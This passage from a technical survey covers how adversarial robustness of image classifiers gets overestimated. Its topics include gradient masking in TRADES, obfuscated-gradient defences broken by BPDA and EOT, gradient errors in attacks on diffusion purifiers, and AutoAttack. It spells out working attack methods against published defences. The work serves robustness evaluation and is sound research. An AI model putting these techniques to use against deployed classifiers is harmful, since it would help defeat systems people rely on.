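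Their toy example has a single input, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. Near 0, moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, while moving left raises the wrong logit gently. PGD moves right and stops at +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly, so it misses the misclassification at −2.

Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack avoids this by spending its first 20 steps on one term alone and the next 80 on the full margin. The term it starts with alternates with each restart. On six of the 17 CIFAR-10 models they tested, accuracy was more than 2 points lower under this attack than under the best other single attack.

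| Training method | PGD | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 47.96% | 43.82% | 41.51% |
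| JARN-AT1 | 19.36% | 17.32% | 16.55% |

Four of the newer methods looked at least 15 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but were about 8 to 10 points less robust under AutoAttack.

Imbalanced gradients seem to be a separate mechanism. The margin loss has no softmax, and scaling both of its terms by the same constant doesn't change the gradient's direction. Yet an attack with this loss left adversarial interpolation at 73.12%, practically the same as under PGD with cross-entropy. On four of the affected models, an attack that only raised the wrong class's logit did better than one that used the full margin.

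The margin decomposition attack also takes unusually large steps at first, which may explain part of its success. When Croce and Hein attacked the adversarial interpolation model with the margin loss, increasing the step size from a tenth of the budget to twice the budget lowered accuracy from 67.00% to 57.87%.

One likely cause is label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct class less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the wrong classes. This tends to flatten the slopes of the wrong classes' logits. Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without label smoothing. For ordinary adversarial training, it raised PGD accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition, a stronger attack, only changed from 44.70% to 44.54%. Without adversarial training, it raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin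 decomposition stayed at 0%.

Ma and colleagues also propose a ratio that measures how strongly one term dominates, but it predicts the size of the error poorly. One model had a higher ratio than JARN-AT1 yet was 34 points more robust. Their attack also adds little for an evaluator who already uses AutoAttack. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points on any of the 17 models.

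### When TRADES masks its gradients

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is one of the most common baselines in adversarial training. Its loss is

$$L(x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises changes in the model's output under attack, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A higher β puts more weight on stability.

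Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same small network several times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. Only some of the runs produced a model that masked its gradients.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
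| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The masked model looks better on the first two lines but has about half the robustness. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that work, using the model's outputs but no gradients. It normally lowers accuracy less than a good gradient attack does, so Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

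By this test, TRADES's failure rate depends heavily on its settings. The table shows how many runs out of ten were masked at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented masking at β = 3 with a batch size of 128, but not at β = 1. At β = 1 with a batch size of 256, masking occurred in only one of six CIFAR-10 runs but in all ten CIFAR-100 runs. The gap was largest at β = 1 when the learning rate fell during training, with accuracy averaging 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. The best-known CIFAR-10 TRADES model fell only from a reported 56.43% to 53.08% in Croce and Hein's tests, so these results don't discredit every TRADES model.

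Li and colleagues saved the version of each model with the highest PGD accuracy on a separate set of images. If masking raises PGD accuracy in some epochs (passes through the training data), this common procedure tends to select the versions from those epochs, even when nobody intends it to.

They suspect that the KL term causes the problem, because it compares the model's output with its own earlier output rather than the correct label. The model may learn to neutralise the specific changes that the training attack makes. In the masked runs, it sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than the originals. In one run, the KL term's gradient spiked when masking began, while the first term's gradient stayed steady. But this explanation does not easily account for masking being most common at β = 1, where the KL term has the least weight.

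### Detecting and repairing it during training

Running AutoAttack after every epoch would take too long, so Li and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further PGD could still raise the loss, judging by the slope at the point $x^k$ where it stopped:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\rangle.$$

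Here $x^0$ is the original image. The first term is the largest increase this slope would allow within the budget, and the second is the part the attack has already achieved. A value near zero normally means PGD has converged. When masking began, FOSC jumped and the gradients from different PGD steps agreed less with each other, but PGD accuracy barely changed.

FOSC would miss the distilled models, however. If the gradient is zero, both terms are zero, and an attack that never moved gets a perfect score. FOSC also grows with the size of the gradient, so a threshold that works for one model may not suit another. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a framework for automated testing, uses FOSC to screen models and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged were flagged correctly, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed.

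In some runs, masking ended without any intervention. Accuracy on the training images dipped slightly, FOSC dropped to almost zero, and training continued normally. Li and colleagues think a difficult batch forced a large change in the weights, so they tried to cause such a change deliberately. Whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold, their method adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also never saves a model whose FOSC is above the threshold.

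With the seeds that had produced masked models, the repair reduced the average gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, but PGD accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, so a developer who judged the repair by PGD alone would have rejected it.

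## Defences with non-differentiable or random steps

Some defences include a step that gives PGD no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, or a step that changes at random each time the model runs. These defences can look robust even if the classifier behind that step is ordinary. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on steps like these, and adaptive attacks broke six completely and one partly.

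### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient obfuscated if the defence's design makes gradient masking unavoidable. Masking from a saturated softmax is different because the saturation develops during training. They divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because some step isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost always leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

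A stochastic gradient varies from run to run because the defence makes random choices. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives about 12,500 possible versions of each image.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the steps, and the product can become tiny or enormous. In PixelDefend, Song and colleagues used a generative model to look for the most probable image close to the input, and passed that image to the classifier.

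All figures below are for changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255) per pixel. The claimed figure for random resizing counts only images that the model originally classified correctly.

| Defence | Gradient | Data set | Claimed accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
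| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Buckman and colleagues also combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack. Their own transfer attack had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which should have made them suspicious of the higher figure. The new attack reduced it to 30%, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD training without the encoding, probably because the model had trained against a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

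The two defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. For one of them, the inventors had tested with Carlini and Wagner's attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the budget. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%.

### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

Many of these defences have the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ processes the image and $f$ is an ordinary classifier. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real $g$ to compute the output, but replaces it with a smooth function when it works backwards to the gradient. If $g$ changes images only slightly, the simplest replacement is the identity, whose slope is 1:

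$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one decimal place, and the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by $4.3-10u$, where $u$ is the rounded value of one pixel. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. It rounds to 0.4, so the correct class leads by 0.3. A slight change to the pixel doesn't alter the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1. The estimated slope of the lead is then −10, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Two steps of 0.02 take it to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the correct class falls behind by 0.7.

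The attacker still needs the real rounding on the forward pass. Without it, the attack would seem to succeed after one step, at 0.44, where the formula gives −0.1. But the deployed model would round 0.44 to 0.4 and answer correctly. In the 2018 tests, replacing $g$ on both passes was far less effective than BPDA and sometimes failed completely.

Treating the defence as the identity function when computing gradients worked well enough against JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

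Attackers can also train a network to replace a step whose gradient is unusable. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured goods. These detectors measure how far each patch of a photograph is from the nearest stored normal patch. Small changes to the photograph can switch which stored patch is nearest, so the gradient is too noisy to follow. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distance and ran PGD through that network instead. At a budget of 8/255, the attack made normal items score as more anomalous than defective ones.

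### Averaging over the randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker can aim at its average behaviour. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

where each $t_i$ is one random draw of the defence's transformation.

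Suppose the defence shifts the image one pixel left, one pixel right or not at all, with equal probability. The slope of the correct class's lead with respect to one pixel's brightness is 2 after a left shift, 1 without a shift and −1 after a right shift. The average is 2/3, so the attacker should darken the pixel. An attacker who used one draw per step would brighten it in a third of the steps, undoing half the progress made in the other steps. If they always used the right shift, they would brighten it every time.

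Xie and colleagues made a similar mistake. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the image changes it found worked poorly with other patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues succeeded by drawing a new random sample of patterns at each step of their attack.

Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units inside the network. The original tests used an attack with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

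### From PixelDefend to diffusion models

PixelDefend belongs to a family of defences called purification, which try to turn an altered image back into a natural one. The idea has a weakness that has nothing to do with gradients, because a classifier can also get natural-looking images wrong. Defense-GAN, another of the nine defences, replaces a digit with the closest image that a generator $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched directly among the generator's outputs, by minimising

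$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

over the generator's input $z$, where the second term rewards mistakes by the classifier. This avoids differentiating through the purification step. The search found images that fooled the classifier with an average distortion of 0.0027, against 0.0019 without the defence.

A perfect purifier would leave these adversarial images unchanged, because the generator can already produce them. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect, and it changed them enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy to 55%. Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partly.

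The current version of the idea uses diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, first blends the received image with Gaussian noise $n$,

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n,$$

and then has the model remove the noise, in 100 steps on CIFAR-10. The noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's changes while leaving enough of the image to restore. A variant called GDMP also steers each step towards the received image, so that the result keeps more of its content. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts, DiffPure's inventors reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but with estimated gradients.

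### Why the gradient of a purifier goes wrong

BPDA with the identity is a poor choice for attacking diffusion purifiers because the identity doesn't approximate them well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares what several purifiers do to unaltered images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave the images nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers noticeably change their structure.

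Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory, because standard software keeps the intermediate results of all 100 passes through the diffusion model. The original DiffPure paper estimated the gradient with the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) shortened the chain by taking fewer, larger steps during the attack. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) used checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes the other intermediate results during the backward pass. *DiffAttack* also added a loss at every step.

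Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, argue that all the earlier checkpointing code had errors. One is a rounding difference in the time variable, which makes the backward pass recompute each step at a slightly different time from the forward pass. The differences add up, and over DiffPure's full 100 steps the gradient error was as large as the gradient itself. Kassis et al. measured this on a single image and infer that earlier attacks "likely" used the affected library, so it's unclear how many published results this error changed.

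A second error affects GDMP. The received image influences the result both directly and through the steering at each step, but earlier code left out the second path. The steering is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't keep by default.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 8/255, with the same type of classifier throughout. In each case, the evaluators purified the finished adversarial image once.

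| How the attacker got the gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the purifier | – | 90.06% |
| BPDA | – | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | – |
| Checkpointing (Liu and colleagues) | 62.11% | – |
| Fewer, larger steps (Lee and Kim) | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| Checkpointing with extra losses (Kang and colleagues) | 46.88% | – |
| Corrected checkpointing (Kassis and colleagues) | 48.05% | 19.53% |

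The corrected gradient was no more effective against DiffPure than the 2023 approximation, although Kassis and colleagues ran only 10 attack steps. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, reports 45.83% robust accuracy for a 100-step diffusion purifier under PGD with full gradients and EOT. Several groups therefore agree that DiffPure's robust accuracy is a little under 50% in this kind of test.

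The comparison with Liu and colleagues is also less clear than it looks, because Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 draws per step, while earlier work typically used 10 to 20. They found that the noise in the gradient kept falling until about 64 draws. In a second comparison, they used only 10 draws per step and purified each finished image 20 times, counting the attack as successful if any purified copy fooled the classifier. DiffPure's accuracy was 30.86%, compared with the 56.25% that Liu and colleagues had reported under the same rule, and more draws per step can't explain that gap.

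The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the input image only to steer the generation. If the gradient calculation omits this steering path, the attacker gets no meaningful gradient. The defence's reported accuracy was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the path, accuracy fell to 25.78%, even though they purified each image 128 times and classified it by majority vote.

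### How to score a random defence

A random defence may classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If a single run misclassifies the image with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all classify it correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. Whether the image counts as robust depends on the rule for scoring repeated runs, as the following calculation for three images shows.

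| Chance of a correct result | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.4 | $p$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| All of ten runs | 35% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Majority of eleven runs | 99.97% | 75% | 25% |
| At least one of ten runs | almost 100% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

One run per image, averaged over many images, gives a fair estimate of how often a single submission succeeds, but it makes the defence look far too robust if the attacker can try again. A login system might allow five attempts, while a spammer can resend the same picture indefinitely. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *DiffHammer* that an unbiased estimate of the risk from repeated attempts requires at least as many runs per image as the attacker has attempts.

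In 2018, Athalye and colleagues also tried the rule in the last row, the hardest for an attacker, which counts an image as broken only if the model gets it wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell to 0% with random resizing and to below 10% with activation pruning, so lucky draws can't explain those results.

The diffusion studies use the opposite rule, counting an image as a failure if the defence fails on it in even one of ten runs. Wang and colleagues report both this worst case and the average over runs for DiffPure, on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255.

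| Attack | Average run | All ten runs correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Even without an attacker, the worst-case rule lowers accuracy by 14 points, because purification sometimes ruins an unaltered image. A fair comparison must apply the same rule to clean images. Kassis and colleagues instead compare worst-case accuracy under attack with clean accuracy from a single run, which exaggerates the attack's effect.

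They also check ten purified copies at every step of the attack and stop at the first failure, so an image that survives all 100 steps has passed 1,000 runs. An image that fails once might well pass if the attacker submitted it again. The test that purifies only the finished image, 20 times, is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could achieve with 20 attempts.

### Do the random runs share a weakness?

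EOT works well if one change to the image can fool most runs of the defence. Wang and colleagues think this often isn't true of diffusion purification. Gradients from different runs can point in conflicting directions, as in the example above, and averaging them may produce a change that fools few runs. In their tests of three purifiers, between a third and nearly half of the images fooled some of the ten runs but not others.

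The DiffHammer attack searches for the largest group of purifier runs that a single change to the input could fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each run is to belong to this group and weights that run's gradient accordingly. To save time, it backpropagates through the purifier for only one representative run. It came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps, while the other attacks often failed to do so in 150.

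Kassis and colleagues disagree. They found that DiffHammer's code used small purification steps in the forward pass but computed gradients as if the steps were larger. They say that, with correct gradients, an ordinary attack can make the purifier itself produce images that fool the classifier, so it doesn't have to select among runs. They present this as a theorem, but it describes what the attack optimises and not how often it succeeds, so their argument depends on their experiments.

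All the attacks were rerun with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images. "Vote" means the defence purifies ten copies of each image and returns the most common answer.

| Attack | DiffPure, all ten correct | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, all ten correct | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
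| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The corrections clearly matter. DiffHammer's worst-case result for DiffPure dropped from the published 22.66% to 10.16%, and for GDMP from 27.54% to 7.81%. (When Kassis and colleagues quote the original paper's PGD results, they swap the figures for the two purifiers.)

The evidence against selecting runs is weaker. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the worst-case columns to chance, but on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than AutoAttack did, which is rather a lot for chance alone. An attack that concentrates on some of the runs should do better when one failed run is enough than against a vote. DiffPure's worst-case column and GDMP's vote column fit this, although the other two columns show little difference.

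### What majority voting achieves

Kassis and colleagues propose voting over purified copies of each image as the remedy. Using 128 copies instead of ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% for GDMP, even though the attacker also averaged 128 draws per step. Purifying 128 copies takes about 27 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 5 seconds for one copy.

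An accuracy of 47.72% is not a collapse, since it is slightly above the 44.04% that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack, although with only 256 test images the difference could be chance. However, that network needs only one pass per image, and the best adversarially trained models are now above 65%.

Voting also makes the defence more predictable, which can help the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, a purifier with a built-in vote, using ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. On an average run, ordinary PGD with EOT left accuracy at 66.04% and DiffHammer left it at 63.18%. The gap is only about 3 points, apparently because voting makes the runs disagree less, so EOT's averaging works nearly as well as DiffHammer.

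Kassis and colleagues then broke the voting version with a different attack, which passes the image through a chain of adjustable filters that change neighbouring pixels together. They used filters because noise easily hides changes to single pixels but not smooth changes. The attack left either purifier with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a vote of 128 copies, and at most 0.39% on ImageNet with eight copies.

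This attack keeps the difference between the original and altered images below 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, without limiting the change to each pixel. The result therefore doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, but it shows that such a claim is little evidence of robustness to other changes that are hard to see. The weakness isn't confined to purification. When Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.78%.

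### Replies from defenders

Some defenders have accepted much of the criticism. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use, which no real attacker would have. They concluded that diffusion purifiers can't really remove adversarial changes, and that the purifiers' robustness comes from the attacker not knowing how best to change the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* maps how purifiers respond to small changes and similarly finds that they mostly weaken or redirect an adversarial change and seldom restore the original image.

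Liu and colleagues train the diffusion model on adversarial changes to try to add the missing ability, and report improvements across several data sets and attacks. Combining existing purifiers with adversarially trained classifiers has worked less well. Wang and colleagues tried three purifiers with two such classifiers. Under the strongest attack on each pair, average accuracy across runs was never higher than the classifier's accuracy without a purifier. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60.0% to 51.75% when DiffPure was added in front of it.

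A longer purification may also look more robust than it is. *ADBM* finds that adding more noise steadily raises robustness while lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues, however, found that a moderate amount was best. They say short purification does badly partly because attackers can compute its gradients more easily. If so, some of the robustness gained from longer purification may only reflect gradients that are harder to compute.

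Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, accept that standard diffusion purification can fail under adaptive attacks, but argue that purifiers which repeatedly adjust the image to make it more probable are more resilient. Their version combines the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. They report that it improves on earlier purifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, though ℓ2 changes remain harder to defend against. They test it with EOT and gradients through the whole adjustment loop, because they found that attacks which skip part of the loop can make such purifiers look far more robust than they are.

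Results for likelihood maximisation, an older purifier of this type, support the warning more than the claim of resilience. In tests by Wang and colleagues at 8/255, its accuracy averaged 55.27% across runs under BPDA. When the attacks used gradients through the adjustment loop, accuracy fell to 17.99% under PGD and 16.15% under DiffHammer. DiffPure's accuracy under DiffHammer was much higher, at 42.54%.

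## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks, and what it misses

Researchers who test their own defence usually choose the attack, its loss function and its settings, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. AutoAttack removes those choices by running four attacks whose settings Croce and Hein fixed in advance. A tester counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack would probably have exposed the model planted in the Krum experiment. But a later defence kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and only 10.9% under an attack tailored to it.

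### Auto-PGD and its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and the best value differs from model to model. Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, wide enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. It then reviews its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

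- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. The large early steps explore the allowed range, and the small later ones refine the best image. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining three quarters of each new step with a quarter of the previous move.

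The automatic step size makes the attack slightly stronger. Across 43 models, average accuracy under attack with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% for the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% for Auto-PGD. Replacing the loss function as well lowered the average to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

When large logits round the cross-entropy gradient to zero, no step size helps. Croce and Hein therefore gave one version of Auto-PGD a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

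$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when a wrong class takes the lead.

In the defensive distillation example, PGD stalled when the logits were 200, 50 and 0. The DLR loss for these logits is −(200 − 50)/(200 − 0) = −0.75. Dividing the logits by 100 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the loss is still −(2 − 0.5)/(2 − 0) = −0.75.

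The gradient also stays the same. For logits of 200, 50 and 0, the loss weights the three logits' gradients by −0.00125, 0.005 and −0.00375. Dividing the logits by 100 makes these weights 100 times larger and the logits' gradients 100 times smaller, so the two effects cancel. The formula contains no exponentials, so it can't underflow on a confident model as the softmax does.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. For a target $t$, the loss is

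$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}.$$

The denominator has to change because, if the target were the third-highest class, the original denominator would equal the numerator. The loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, so its gradient would be zero. Targeting specific classes can greatly reduce the measured accuracy. On the model from sensible adversarial training, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

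### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest change that fools the model instead of the highest loss within a budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, build it from repeated estimates of the distance to the decision boundary. If the network were linear near the current image, the distance to the boundary with a wrong class $i$ would be

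$$d_i = \frac{|z_i - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\|_1},$$

measured as the largest change to any pixel. One round of the attack has four steps.

1. Find the class whose estimated boundary is nearest.
2. Project both the current image and the original image onto that boundary, and take a point between the two projections.
3. Go slightly further, to cross the boundary if the estimate fell short.
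4. If the new image fools the model, move it 10% of the way back towards the original.

The attack follows the boundary while moving closer to the original image. A single run gives the model's accuracy at every budget ε, because the tester can compare the smallest change found for each image with any ε.

Croce and Hein prove that multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result. The constant cancels in the distance formula, which divides the correct class's lead by the sum of the slopes. If the lead is 150 and the slopes add up to 1,000, the estimated distance is 0.15. Dividing the logits by 100 reduces the lead to 1.5 and the sum of the slopes to 10, so the distance is still 0.15.

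The fourth attack is Square Attack, the gradient-free random search that exposed the masked TRADES models. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

### Would AutoAttack expose the Krum model?

The planted Krum model's large logits stalled PGD, but large logits alone can't stall the DLR loss or FAB. AutoAttack should therefore reduce the model's accuracy almost to zero, as rescaling the logits did. This is an inference, because Zizzo and colleagues report no AutoAttack result for this model.

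Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that is a close parallel, using their own loss instead of the usual cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under FAB and under Auto-PGD with DLR. Croce and Hein don't examine why the cross-entropy attack failed, so the scale of the logits may not be the whole explanation.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

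Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. On 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

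In separate tests on models with random steps, AutoAttack averaged 20 gradients at each step of the attack. It brought accuracy below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

Four of the CIFAR-10 models show that no single attack was reliable. JARN is a training method that shapes the network's gradients. Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network passes on only the largest values in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes.

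| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues' loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| JARN | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

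FAB failed on every image against the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy stayed at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most consistent attack. On every model without random steps, it was less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind.

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all network. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under standard AutoAttack. They had chosen the standard settings partly to limit computation, and those settings were too weak for this model.

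### RobustBench and its warnings

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper that introduced it, *RobustBench* (2020), describes more than 120 evaluations, supplemented by adaptive attacks from other researchers. To be listed, a model must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. According to the project's description, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, a standard benchmark has to restrict what it tests because testing defences in general requires adaptive attacks.

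The leaderboard also flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable, and lists a lower figure where someone has found a better attack. On the software's PyPI page, the maintainers invite people to send such attacks. AutoAttack has run automatic checks since September 2021, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It warns the tester if the model seems random, if the model returns probabilities instead of logits, if some images have zero gradient, or if Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed. The zero-gradient warning would probably appear for the planted Krum model.

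*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports that the top scores at 8/255 in August 2024 were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. More recent tests of leading models show modest progress. In April 2026, *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity) reported 44.3% for a CIFAR-100 model under a combination of two Auto-PGD attacks.

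### A defence that passed

Fort and Lakshminarayanan cited those leaderboard scores because their own three-part defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, seemed to rival them without adversarial training. They reported scores of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, which rose to about 78% and 51% with a little adversarial training.

The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. The defence adds noise to each copy, shifts it by a few pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

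The defence also takes a prediction from each of many layers, not just the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an image of a dog is altered so that the final layer predicts "car", the earlier layers still mostly predict "dog". An attacker should therefore have to fool many layers at once.

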